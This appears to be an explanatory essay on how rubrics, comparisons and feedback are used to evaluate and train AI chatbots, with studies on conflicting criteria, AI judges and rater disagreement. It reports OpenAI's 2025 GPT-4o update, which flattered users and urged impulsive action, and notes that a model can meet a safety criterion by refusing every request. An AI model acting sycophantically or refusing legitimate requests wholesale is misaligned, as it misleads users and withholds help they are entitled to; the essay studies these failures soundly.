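On Arena-Hard, preferences alone scored almost ten points higher than the rubric alone, and adding the rubric to them helped only a little. But Arena-Hard relies on overall comparisons between answers, which favours a reward based on the same kind of judgement. The remainder after the subtraction may also include the usual bias toward length and formatting. Xia and colleagues tested it only on general chat, because suitable preference models for medicine and science weren't readily available.

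## Who decides when the listed criteria conflict?

Suppose a developer adds civility to the form for the bread answers. One answer is thorough but condescending, and another is civil but doesn't mention that a cold kitchen can stop dough from rising. The form now lists everything the rater cares about, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give civility relative to thoroughness before the scores can show which answer is better.

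Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give an example in which a user asks how to get to campus. Answer A offers two options, walking and the bus, and mentions that walking is free. Answer B briefly recommends one option. The rubric has four criteria and permits a range of weights, including these two sets:

| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B | First set of weights | Second set of weights |
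|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Answer A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 with the first set of weights and loses by 0.30 to 0.70 with the second. Nobody disputes the eight scores, so a judge that names a winner must be relying on something outside the rubric, such as a belief that a person in a hurry wants a single recommendation. Pan and colleagues call it "silent value completion" when a judge gives a definite verdict without stating the trade-off it depends on. The term describes the judge's output, not its reasoning or intentions.

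When a judge reads the whole list and returns one verdict or mark, readers can't see how it weighed the criteria against each other. The variant that gave Gunjal and colleagues their best results works this way. They mention as an advantage that nobody has to tune the weights by hand, but this also means the weights aren't written down. A weighted sum with published weights avoids this problem because anyone can see the trade-off.

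### Verdicts that hold under all permitted weights

Pan and colleagues test whether a rubric supports a verdict by calculating A's lead over B under every permitted set of weights. They name a winner only if the lowest and highest leads are both positive or both negative. In the campus example, the lead runs from −0.40 to +0.40, so there is no winner. If the rubric's author also required the first two criteria together to carry at least 0.6 of the total weight, A would lead by at least 0.20 and win.

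If the author requires only that every criterion carry some weight, an answer wins when it is at least as good as the other on every criterion and better on at least one. Economists call this Pareto dominance. If each of five criteria can favour answer A, answer B or neither, there are 243 possible patterns. One answer dominates in 62 of them, the answers are equal in one, and the criteria conflict in the other 180.

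Criteria conflict less often than that on real pairs of answers. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o compared pairs of answers from two safety datasets on 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". At least two principles favoured different answers in 15% to 20% of the pairs.

### How AI judges choose a winner

Pan and colleagues built a test called TradeoffBench from simple tasks, such as saying whether 66 or 11 is larger. Its five criteria are correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. In the main experiment, the judges received the correct result for each criterion, so they didn't have to read any answers. They also received an explicit rule to reply "underdetermined" if the criteria conflicted, and not to invent weights or go by the majority.

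Six models that answered without first writing out intermediate steps handled every case of dominance or equality correctly, but they picked a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts. When the researchers swapped the positions of the two answers, the models stuck with the same answer in 577 cases, always the one that won more criteria. Many other verdicts depended on position. One model picked a winner 119 times in the original order, always the answer shown first.

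Reasoning nearly eliminated these errors. In a separate test, three models judged all 180 conflicting patterns in several formats. They broke the rule in 2,075 of 9,720 judgements without reasoning and in two with it.

Even a judge that can follow a rule for resolving conflicts between criteria needs to be given one. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model, read the answers to 200 conflicting pairs in both orders, for a total of 400 judgements. With the explicit rule, it never picked a winner. When the instructions left the trade-off open, it picked a winner 176 times, although it could have replied "underdetermined". In 119 of those cases (29.8% of the 400 judgements), it didn't state the premise behind its choice.

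GPT-6.1-sol seems mostly to have counted criteria. It picked a winner in 5% of conflicts with one criterion on each side, 66% of those with two against one, and 96% of those with four against one. Counting gives the use of a required word the same importance as a correct answer.

The researchers deliberately included many conflicts in these artificial tasks, so the percentages don't show how often judges do this in ordinary use. But the usual instructions probably make it more common. When the six smaller models were simply asked which answer was better, with a tie allowed, they picked a winner in 97% to 100% of a subset of 849 conflicts.

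Different judges also resolve conflicts differently. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 21 AI judges compared pairs of answers overall and on 87 attributes. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed 85.9% of the time on which answer had more of a given attribute, excluding two judges that were strongly swayed by the order of the answers. Agreement was lower on some important attributes, such as factual accuracy (64.2%).

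The researchers then estimated how much weight each judge gave to each attribute. The weights were stable for each judge but differed between judges. One of Google's Gemma models weighted empathy above correctness, and another weighted following instructions above correctness. A developer who replaces one AI judge with another may therefore change the weights without editing the rubric.

### How people choose a winner

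People also disagree about trade-offs between criteria. In the MultiPref dataset, four raters compare each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and choose an overall winner. Pan and colleagues found 23 pairs in which the criteria conflicted and all four raters agreed about which answer each criterion favoured. In seven of these pairs, raters still chose opposite winners. In four of the seven, even raters who had given identical scores chose opposite winners. Raters never did this in the 50 pairs where they agreed on the criteria and the criteria didn't conflict.

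The sample is small, but it separates differences in priorities from differences in perception. In most of the dataset, raters differ in both. Pan and colleagues applied the dominance rule to each rater's own criterion scores in 2,707 judgements where the rater had chosen an overall winner. The result contradicted the rater's choice in 16 cases (0.6%). When they used the average scores of the other three raters instead, it contradicted the choice in 780 cases (28.8%).

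A single other rater's scores did no better than the average in a slightly smaller set of cases, so averaging wasn't the cause. The rule was the same throughout and was never needed to settle a conflict. A developer can therefore apply a rule perfectly to pooled scores and still misrepresent more than a quarter of the raters' choices.

The 0.6% figure may make raters look more consistent than they are. If the halo effect leads a rater to give her favourite answer better scores on every criterion, her scores will match her choice whether or not they caused it. Some of the gap between 0.6% and 28.8% could reflect the halo effect instead of real differences in how people see helpfulness or truth.

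A trained model may also prioritise criteria differently from the people whose ratings it was trained on. Buyl and colleagues estimated how people who rated answers for harmlessness ranked 21 principles when these conflicted. Rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty came near the top, and being helpful and protecting free speech came near the bottom, but none took priority in every conflict. The researchers then trained two reward models on these ratings, and each ranked 14% to 21% of the pairs of principles in the opposite order from the raters. The two language models trained with these rewards reversed 71% and 44% of the pairs, no better than before training. The researchers used GPT-4o to judge which answer each principle favoured, so its errors affect all these figures.

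### Equal weights

Giving every criterion the same weight assumes that they all matter equally, so it is less neutral than it looks. It favours people who care about whatever the list covers in most detail. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of France. The correct answer, Paris, scores lower than a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing, because the two minor criteria together outweigh correctness.

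Equal weights may not give criteria equal influence. Some AI judges score each criterion by how confident they are that an answer meets it. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* that a criterion's influence is its weight multiplied by the gap between the average scores of answers that meet it and answers that don't. Suppose these averages are 0.9 and 0.1 for "mentions travel cost", but 0.6 and 0.4 for "has a friendly tone". The gaps are 0.8 and 0.2, so with equal weights, travel cost counts four times as much as tone. This favours criteria that are easy for the judge to check.

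Fan and colleagues tried to correct for unequal gaps by rescaling the scores so that every gap was the same. They used the true answers to do this, which a developer wouldn't normally have, and the results still got worse. On one dataset, the share of groups of answers in the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because enlarging a small gap also magnifies the judge's errors.

### Weights from the author or an AI model

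An author who weights the criteria can make correctness count for more than headings. This assumes the author knows what matters to the model's users, and it favours users who share the author's priorities. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of AI-built financial spreadsheets, finance experts gave each category of criteria a fixed share of the total, so splitting one criterion into several doesn't raise its category's weight. The weights of single criteria range from 0.08% for the right file extension to 10.36% for the accuracy of the final calculation. Most people would accept that order, but it would be harder to find experts who could settle how much a civil tone should count.

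*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) treats an author's weights as a claim that others can test. It compares the order of the weights with an expert panel's views on which criteria are essential. It also calculates how much of the score an answer can keep if it fails one essential criterion but meets all the others. In the Paris example with equal weights, a wrong answer could keep two thirds of the score.

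Yang and colleagues leave the weights to an AI model, which picks the more important criterion in each pair. That criterion should get a fixed multiple of the other's weight. Suppose the Paris rubric has three criteria, and the model ranks correctness first and the heading and friendly closing equal second. With a multiple of 2, the weights are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, and the wrong answer ties with the right one. With a multiple of 3, the weights are 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and the right answer wins.

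The researchers chose the multiple separately for each benchmark, although every value they tried from 2 upward gave similar results. The method chose the preferred answer more often than equal weights did on all six benchmarks, and the largest gain was from 72.0% to 76.2%. Models trained with its weights also did better than models trained with equal weights. But the benchmarks record particular people's preferences, so the gains show only that the weights suit those people.

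### Weights fitted to overall preferences

A developer can instead estimate the weights from raters' overall choices, which favours the typical rater in the sample. Omitted criteria can bias the estimates, and the method usually assumes that people add up weighted scores. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, cite a study of 20 people's views on who should get a kidney transplant. Half of them used thresholds or other rules that don't fit a weighted sum. Kitch and Shah prove that a weighted sum fitted to such judgements can rank the criteria in the wrong order of importance.

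Their own method assumes only that a better score on a criterion never lowers the overall judgement. They applied it to reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference whose reviewers score papers on contribution, soundness and presentation and also give an overall rating. In a simplified model of the process, nearly 16% of decisions on papers would change if the typical way of combining the three scores replaced each reviewer's own. Decisions would depend less on which reviewer an author gets, but the change would also overrule a reviewer who had a good reason to give soundness more weight than others do.

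Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* that giving each person their own weights, which might seem fairer, didn't reliably improve predictions in PRISM or another large dataset. Perhaps the raters had similar priorities, or the method couldn't detect the differences. Even accurate personal weights wouldn't settle whose weights should count. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes fitting a reward model to each rater and then selecting a jury of these models democratically.

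### Putting safety first

When one criterion has strict priority, doing well on the others can't make up for failing it. In *GRPO for Financial Advice Generation* (2026), an AI judge scores business advice on ten quality criteria, but the reward drops to zero if following the advice would cause the business significant harm. *CARE* (2026) describes a similar veto for any answer that breaks a hard constraint.

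These rules set a minimum, and answers that meet it are then compared on the other criteria. A full ranking of criteria, known as lexical priority, is stricter. If safety ranks first and is scored from 1 to 5, a useless answer that scores 4.9 on safety beats an excellent one that scores 4.8. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) defends lexical priorities for matters such as obeying a shutdown instruction, but accepts that they are much harder to apply when instructions are vague and outcomes uncertain.

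Putting safety first favours the people an unsafe answer could hurt over people with legitimate requests that look dangerous, such as a nurse who asks what dose of a drug is lethal. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* points out that a model can satisfy a safety criterion completely by refusing every request. Giving safety a veto also makes the judge's mistakes more serious, because one false alarm overrides all the other criteria.

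A developer can also protect safety without a veto. One rule that Pan and colleagues tested lets safety carry up to 0.55 of the weight and each of the other three criteria up to 0.40. If one answer is better on safety and the other is better on the remaining criteria, different permitted weights produce different winners, so the rule gives no verdict. A person could then review the case.

### When a developer needs a winner

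Withholding a verdict isn't always practical. A company choosing between two versions of a chatbot has to release one of them, and a model trained only on pairs without conflicts would learn little about trade-offs. Pan and colleagues accept that an evaluator may have to choose. They propose that the evaluator declare and record the added premise, then work out the verdict again from the narrower set of weights.

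On HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compare answers on four criteria and choose an overall winner, the dominance rule gave a verdict in 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons. The researchers then assumed that each criterion has a weight between 0.20 and 0.40. If three criteria favour A and one favours B, A's lead is now at least 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, so A wins. If two favour A, one favours B and one is tied, the lead could be zero, so there is still no verdict.

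The premise raised the share of comparisons with a verdict to 80.5%. Where people had chosen a winner, the new verdicts contradicted them 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the dominance rule. Equal weights gave a verdict in 87.8% of comparisons and contradicted people in 1.9% of them. On this dataset, a judge that counted criteria without saying so would usually have agreed with people. But nobody could have told which of its verdicts depended on the count, or disputed the decision to count.

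The risk of contradicting a rater can be much higher elsewhere. In MultiPref, the researchers inferred each rater's permitted weights from up to four of her earlier choices. Of the 106 extra verdicts this allowed, 16 (15%) contradicted the rater.

It may also be impossible to declare every trade-off in advance. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that a principle like "avoid harm" doesn't specify how much it should count against other principles in a borderline case, so someone has to interpret it each time. Buyl and colleagues consider this discretion unavoidable, as it is in the courts. An AI judge could still give a reason for each verdict, such as "B wins because this user asked for a quick answer". People could then challenge the reason, although it might not be what produced the verdict.

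Developers can write explicit rules only for the conflicts that cause the most disagreement. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports a test of twelve models on more than 300,000 scenarios that set one value against another. Where the models disagreed most, they violated their developers' written specifications 5 to 13 times as often. The study recommends clarifying the specifications for those scenarios first.

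## Do overall comparisons or free comments avoid the problem?

Every way of weighting a list of criteria favours someone, so a developer might prefer to drop the list and ask raters which answer is better, or let them comment freely. University teachers have long argued about a similar choice, because they also judge work whose quality nobody can measure directly. Some mark an essay criterion by criterion and add up the marks, while others give one grade for the essay as a whole.

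### The case against preset criteria

Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that marking by preset criteria can give the wrong grade even when the teacher makes no mistakes. An essay may stand out for a quality that the teacher recognises only on reading it. If that quality isn't among the criteria the students received, a teacher following the rules can't count it, because the list works like a contract with the students. Raising the score on another criterion to compensate would misreport the reason for the grade.

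Such cases are likely because any list is only a sample of what could matter. Published marking schemes for written work commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but one collection compiled from such schemes had more than 50 and was still incomplete. Sadler thinks a longer list wouldn't solve the problem, because some qualities may be impossible to put into words and criteria affect one another. Six criteria form 15 pairs, and a combination can matter more than the two scores taken separately.

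Many teachers adjust the criterion scores until they add up to the grade they think the work deserves. The completed form then looks as if the criteria had produced the grade. A rater who takes a point off the bread answer's completeness score because of the answer's tone does much the same thing.

These observations come from conversations with academics, and Sadler doesn't estimate how often the problems occur. In *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, Panadero and Jonsson (2020) object that several critics rely on anecdotes or personal experience, and that some have only a narrow use of rubrics in mind, such as high-stakes tests. They want researchers to test the supposed limitations instead.

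Another reply is that students can't easily contest a standard that nobody wrote down. A teacher who grades by overall impression may be enforcing a personal taste. Sadler accepts that this kind of marking has well-documented faults. A grade can depend on how good the previous essay was, on what the teacher knows about the student, or on the student's race or gender. Teachers also become stricter or more lenient as they work through a pile. He expects some of these faults to affect criterion scores too.

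One argument for preset criteria is that it is unfair to mark a student down for something she didn't know would count. This argument doesn't apply to language models, because nobody owes a model that warning. A developer can add a criterion in the middle of training. But users and the public still have an interest in knowing which standards a chatbot follows, and an overall grade doesn't reveal those standards.

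### A direct test with lawyers

*JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on legal work with 51 practising lawyers, who had 3 to 35 years of experience. It used 30 realistic tasks, such as rewriting a contract clause in the client's favour or drafting counterarguments to an opponent's brief.

The researchers needed a standard of quality that came from neither method, so they told Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers that were "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six dimensions, including analytical depth, completeness and nuance. For each task, a lawyer saw one answer from each level and either scored all three on a rubric that legal experts had written for the task or compared them in pairs. The lawyers alternated between the methods, so nobody used both on the same task.

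| Measure | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements collected | 1,530 | 1,539 |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| How often the answer from the higher level won | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

To calculate the rank correlations, the researchers pooled all the judgements on a task and ranked the three levels. The correlation is 1 if the levels are ranked in the intended order, 0.5 if two neighbours are swapped, and −1 if the order is reversed. An average of 0.908 means that the pooled comparisons gave the intended order, or something close to it, for most tasks.

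Single comparisons were much less accurate, with the lawyers picking the intended winner only about two thirds of the time. Pooling comparisons helps because their errors partly cancel out. The lawyers made about 17 comparisons per pair of levels on each task. If 17 independent judgements each have a 66.9% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. But pooling rubric scores can't correct an error that comes from the rubric.

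The rubrics seem to have missed many of the differences between levels. When the researchers compared answers from two levels on a single criterion, the answers got the same number of points about three quarters of the time. Eight AI judges also picked the intended winner more often by comparing answers than by scoring them. Penalties were part of the problem for one of them, GPT-5.4, which gave better answers more points but also deducted more. Its rubric results improved substantially once the researchers ignored the deductions, but doing the same for the lawyers made little difference.

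The experiment doesn't show that comparisons beat rubrics in general. The intended order came from a list of six dimensions, and the experts who wrote the rubrics weren't trying to measure those six. A rubric written for that purpose might have done better. The instructions also raised or lowered all six dimensions together, but real legal work is often strong in one respect and weak in another.

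### How much of the advantage is length?

The better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original comparisons. Yang and colleagues therefore brought back 12 of the lawyers to rejudge 300 of their pairs. They kept each excellent answer the same but had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer than the excellent answer by about as much as it had been shorter. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

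The researchers estimated the role of length with a simple model. Let L be the percentage points that an answer gains by being longer, and Q the points that the excellent answer gains from everything else:

50 + Q + L = 70.3 (excellent answer longer)

50 + Q − L = 43.7 (excellent answer shorter)

The solution is L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. Length is therefore associated with 13.3 of the 20.3 points by which the excellent answers originally beat chance, or about 66%. This assumes that being longer helps an excellent answer as much as being shorter hurts it, and that rewriting the weaker answer changed nothing else that mattered. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 44% to 94%.

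The lawyers may have had good reasons to prefer longer answers. A longer memo can cover more exceptions, and the rewritten answers may have contained more useful analysis. But a larger difference in length didn't reliably make the lawyers more likely to choose the longer answer. The higher level won 64.0% of comparisons with the smallest differences in word count and 65.7% of those with the largest.

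The 66% refers to the excellent answers' advantage over chance. It can't be applied to the advantage of comparisons over rubrics, because the lawyers didn't repeat the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed. Under the model, excellent answers would win 57.0% of comparisons if length were balanced. That is close to the 54.2% for rubrics in the original experiment, although the two figures cover different pairs and length may have raised the rubric figure too. Comparisons were clearly faster than rubrics, but it is less clear that they were much better at detecting quality apart from length.

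### What thumbs-up data rewarded

A thumbs-up button collects an overall opinion without naming any criteria. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the release.

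According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several differently weighted reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. An update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI considers these clicks useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

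The episode shows how a value can get into training without being on any list. Clicks could reward agreeing with the user without anyone at OpenAI having to write that down as a criterion. The episode isn't a clean test of thumbs data, though, because the same update changed how the model used memory and recent information. The timing of the clicks probably contributed, since a user who asks whether to quit her job can reward a reassuring answer immediately but may need months to find out whether it was good advice. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, acknowledges that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Developers who collect feedback without criteria still decide whom to ask, when to ask them and how much their answers should count.

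Free comments did pick up the problem before the release. Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although none named sycophancy. But the standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good, so OpenAI released the update. The company had no pre-release test for sycophancy, even though it discouraged sycophancy in its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave.

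OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. It said it would add sycophancy to its pre-release tests and let testers' concerns block a release even when the numbers look good. Testing for sycophancy adds an item to a list. Letting testers' concerns block a release matters more for concerns that nobody has listed yet, because an open comment can protect users only if someone has the authority to act on it.

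### Lists that raters can edit

A developer could also keep the list but let raters change it. Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) tried this in *CLR-voyance* with a model that advises hospital doctors. For each patient, an AI model wrote a question, a reference answer and a rubric, using records of what the hospital did next. Two orthopaedic surgeons and two family doctors then reviewed the rubrics, completing 230 reviews across 101 patients.

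The doctors could reject a criterion, reword it, move it up or down, or add a new one. They did this before seeing the answer they had to grade, so that the answer wouldn't influence the list. They could still revise the list afterwards, but they couldn't change how many points a criterion was worth.

The doctors accepted 89% of the criteria, reworded 38 and added 30. One surgeon wrote all 30 additions and 33 of the rewordings. The other surgeon reworded the remaining five, and the family doctors neither reworded nor added any. Eight of the additions called for examining the patient first, and seven concerned care after an operation. These seem to fill real gaps in the AI-written rubrics.

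The family doctors had objections they could have turned into criteria. One of them wrote most of the study's 387 comments (275 or 343, since the paper gives conflicting counts). This doctor complained, for example, that the model's answers included thinking aloud such as "Okay lets tackle", that it invented a 45-year-old man with a heart attack when the patient was a woman in her seventies, and that Chinese characters appeared in the middle of the text. But the doctor added no criteria about any of these faults. A developer who counted only the edits would have concluded that the rubrics suited the family doctors almost perfectly.

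The doctors may have added few criteria because writing one takes more effort than accepting one, and they had to phrase each new criterion so that it had a yes-or-no answer. Like the people who saw a shortened fault tree, they may also have failed to notice what was missing from a plausible list. An experiment could test this by having some doctors write their own criteria before seeing the AI's.

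Editing can also remove protections. The rubrics contained 71 criteria that deducted points for unsafe or otherwise bad behaviour, and the doctors kept only 27 (38%). It isn't clear why they rejected so many. The remaining criteria relied even more on rewarding what an answer contains, an imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues blamed for long and error-prone answers.

The doctors also wanted different things. One surgeon praised the model's exhaustive answers, because a doctor who misses something can face charges of negligence. One family doctor wanted the main point first and thought it unwise to order every possible test when resources are limited. In blind comparisons, the surgeons preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-5's 85.6% of the time, compared with 48.0% for the family doctors. If both groups could edit one shared rubric, someone would still have to choose between "covers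 every possible diagnosis" and "recommends only the most important tests".

Nagar and colleagues included the edited rubrics as examples in the prompt for the model that writes new ones. This gives the doctors some influence over later rubrics, but mainly passes on the views of the surgeon who made most of the edits. The researchers also gave each of two AI judges five examples of the doctors' verdicts. One judge agreed with the doctors 76.7% of the time with or without the examples, and the other's agreement rose only from 77.3% to 77.7%.

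### Lists that the public can extend

In a wiki survey, participants can add options for later participants to consider. In 2010, the New York City Mayor's Office used one to collect ideas for "a greener, greater New York City". The office started with 25 ideas of its own. Visitors to a website could compare as many pairs of ideas as they liked, choosing the better idea in each pair or answering "I can't decide". They could also submit ideas, which the Mayor's Office had to approve before others could vote on them.

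Over about four months, 1,436 people made 31,893 choices and submitted 464 ideas. Salganik and Karen Levy report that participants contributed 8 of the 10 most popular ideas. In a similar survey on education for the OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, participants contributed 7 of the top 10.

Despite these figures, participants' ideas scored lower on average than the city's own. The Mayor's Office approved 244 of them, which made up 91% of the final pool of 269, so about nine of the top ten would be theirs by chance. But there were many of them and their quality varied widely, so some were very popular. The most popular additions matter more than the average for finding out what a list lacks.

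Some of the popular additions were new to the officials. One proposed connecting ships to the electricity grid so that they wouldn't run their engines in port, which combined energy and freight, two subjects the office handled separately. Others put a familiar aim in new words. The most popular idea was to keep the city's drinking water clean by banning fracking, a method of extracting gas, in the area the water comes from. An official said the office would have written only "protect the watershed". Voters might have responded differently to that wording.

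Raters could use a similar system to build a feedback form. One rater might write "talks down to the user", and later raters could choose whether that or "leaves out a step" is the worse fault. If the new item often won, the developer would add it to the form. Unlike an "other" box, this would show how many people share a concern that only one of them raised. However, answers that raters had already judged would have no score for the new criterion, so the developer would have to pay for new ratings or train without them.

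Participants could add answers but not change the question, and the Mayor's Office decided which additions were inappropriate or duplicates. The participants were also volunteers, so the results don't show what New Yorkers as a whole wanted. Many of them presumably heard about the survey at community meetings or on social media. Salganik and Levy suggest combining wiki surveys with random samples.

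For Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans in 2023 to vote on principles for a chatbot and let them propose their own. Participants could therefore go beyond the examples they were given, but the organisers screened the proposals, merged similar ones and reworded the popular ones as instructions that an AI judge could apply.

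After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it was exploring "broader, democratic feedback" on how ChatGPT behaves by default. In its collective alignment work later in 2025, about 1,000 people ranked answers to contentious requests and explained their rankings, and the company compared their views with its Model Spec. The explanations let people raise considerations the company hadn't thought of. But OpenAI chose the requests and decided which disagreements should lead to changes in the document. In both projects, the public could influence the standards for a model, but the company kept the final say.

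### Cost, agreement and the chance to object

Comparing answers costs less than scoring them on a rubric when there are only a few to judge. The lawyers' 242 hours were worth an estimated $48,500, and a comparison takes less than half as long as a rubric score, so the switch would save a good deal. But the number of pairs grows quickly as answers are added. At the lawyers' median speed, comparing all 45 pairs of ten answers would take about 86 minutes, while scoring each answer once on a rubric would take about 47 minutes. Developers can avoid this by comparing only some of the pairs. A rubric also has to be written by experts, but an AI judge can then apply it cheaply to any number of answers.

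Comments take more work to process, and in the hospital study the number varied widely from person to person. One family doctor wrote hundreds, and the other wrote only one across 676 criteria. If a developer simply counted comments, the first doctor's concerns would outweigh everyone else's.

Comparisons fared worse in the hospital study than in JudgmentBench. The study measured agreement between doctors on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. When two doctors judged whether an answer met a criterion, their agreement was 0.70. When they chose the better of two answers, it was only 0.03 for the surgeons and 0.05 for the family doctors. The surgeons' figure is misleading, because they made the same choice 78.2% of the time. It is low because both surgeons nearly always chose the same model, which makes agreement by chance very likely. The family doctors made the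 same choice only 47.4% of the time.

The doctors may also have chosen too quickly. The surgeons' median times were 13 and 18 seconds per decision, and the trained model's answers averaged about 8,300 characters, so they can't have read both answers in full unless they did most of the reading before the timer started. When they picked a winner, they chose the longer answer 88.9% of the time, as one would expect if they judged partly by length.

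As Yang and colleagues point out, however, a rubric narrows what raters pay attention to. This can make their criterion scores reliable even if they are all missing the same thing. If the same raters disagreed about which answer was better overall, that might be the first sign that the form left something out.

Rubrics are the easiest method to challenge, because people can dispute a published criterion. Readers have nothing specific to dispute in a report that raters preferred a chatbot's answers 67% of the time, though a written reason for each preference would help.

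Yang and colleagues suggest using a rubric to inform comparisons rather than to produce a score. The lawyers' results partly support this, since the rubrics were poor at ranking answers but could still show which points an answer missed. To keep the rubric from shaping their first judgement, raters could choose the better answer and give a reason, then check both answers against the rubric and say whether they had changed their minds. This would take longer than a comparison alone, but it would show what the rubric had changed.

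## How could a list of criteria be audited?

Developers who already have thousands of raters' choices between answers can check them for missing criteria before changing a form. If raters keep choosing answers that share some quality, and no item on the form covers it, the list probably leaves out something they care about. It is better to find these qualities in the data, because an auditor who decides in advance which ones to test has only written another fixed list.

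### Finding criteria in people's choices

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, do this in four steps:

1. A language model turns each answer into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers subtract one answer's numbers from the other's to represent how the two differ.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rebuilds its input from a few components, learns 32 recurring kinds of difference, called features. About four of them are active in a typical pair.
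3. Another language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". A further model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the results don't match.
4. A regression estimates how much each remaining feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with the difference in length held constant.

The researchers applied this to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. These are some of the features they found:

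| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |

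In the first two datasets, people judged answers without being asked about sustainability or refusals. Participants in Community Alignment ranked answers by their own preferences, and visitors to LMArena, a website for comparing chatbots, vote for the better answer.

A feature like this needs to be checked before it becomes a criterion. When Movva and colleagues read the examples behind the sustainability result, they found that sustainability mostly had nothing to do with what the user had asked, so the missing criterion was closer to "stays on the subject". Hostility to environmentalism was a less likely explanation, since 75% of the participants placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model fitted to these choices could still learn to mark down sustainability even when a user asks about it.

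An audit can show that raters value something without showing that a developer should reward it. In many of the LMArena pairs involving refusals, one answer correctly refused a harmful request, the other complied, and people voted for the one that complied. The researchers reversed the votes in the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and its other scores hardly changed.

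The 32 features predicted people's choices with an average score of 0.672, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An ordinary reward model that reads the answers scored 0.766. The features captured 93% of the reward model's advantage over guessing on LMArena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, so they leave most of what drives choices in HH-RLHF undescribed.

As another check, an AI judge compared participants' written reasons for their choices with the features active in each of 5,000 pairs from Community Alignment. At least one feature matched in 60.4% of cases. With four randomly chosen inactive features instead, the rate was 33.3%, so some of the matches must come from vague reasons or a lenient judge.

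Like the AI comparisons that Rezaei and colleagues use to add criteria, the method can detect only qualities that differ between the answers in a pair. The way developers generate answers therefore limits what an audit can find. PRISM's answers come from 21 models and differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's answers come from a single model prompted for diverse values, and they differ more in content. An audit with 32 features can also miss rare qualities. With 128 features on Community Alignment, the researchers found 72 distinct ones instead of 24.

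Averages hide minorities too. Most participants in Community Alignment preferred lists to paragraphs, but the researchers estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs.

### Two audits from 2024

Earlier attempts used older models, so their figures are now mainly of historical interest. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) had a language model read pairs of answers and people's choices between them, then propose principles that would explain those choices, such as "select the more polite output". They grouped similar principles, kept one from each group, tested how well each predicted the choices, and discarded those that didn't help.

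They first tried this on artificial data with known rules, including a preference for cats over dogs, and the resulting principles often closely matched them. On real data, the principle "select the response that provides a numbered list format" agreed with people's choices in 73% of the AlpacaEval pairs to which it applied, and 72% of those in PRISM. A principle favouring overly long answers agreed with 57% of choices in Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called. People in PRISM tended to favour answers that put neutrality ahead of information, while people in Chatbot Arena tended to reject them.

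Findeis and colleagues don't claim that the principles their method finds caused the raters' choices. Raters may never have thought about numbered lists, and a different set of principles might explain the same choices equally well. By default, the method also drops any principle that applies to less than 10% of the pairs. This keeps the list short, but it could remove a principle against condescension if condescending answers were rare.

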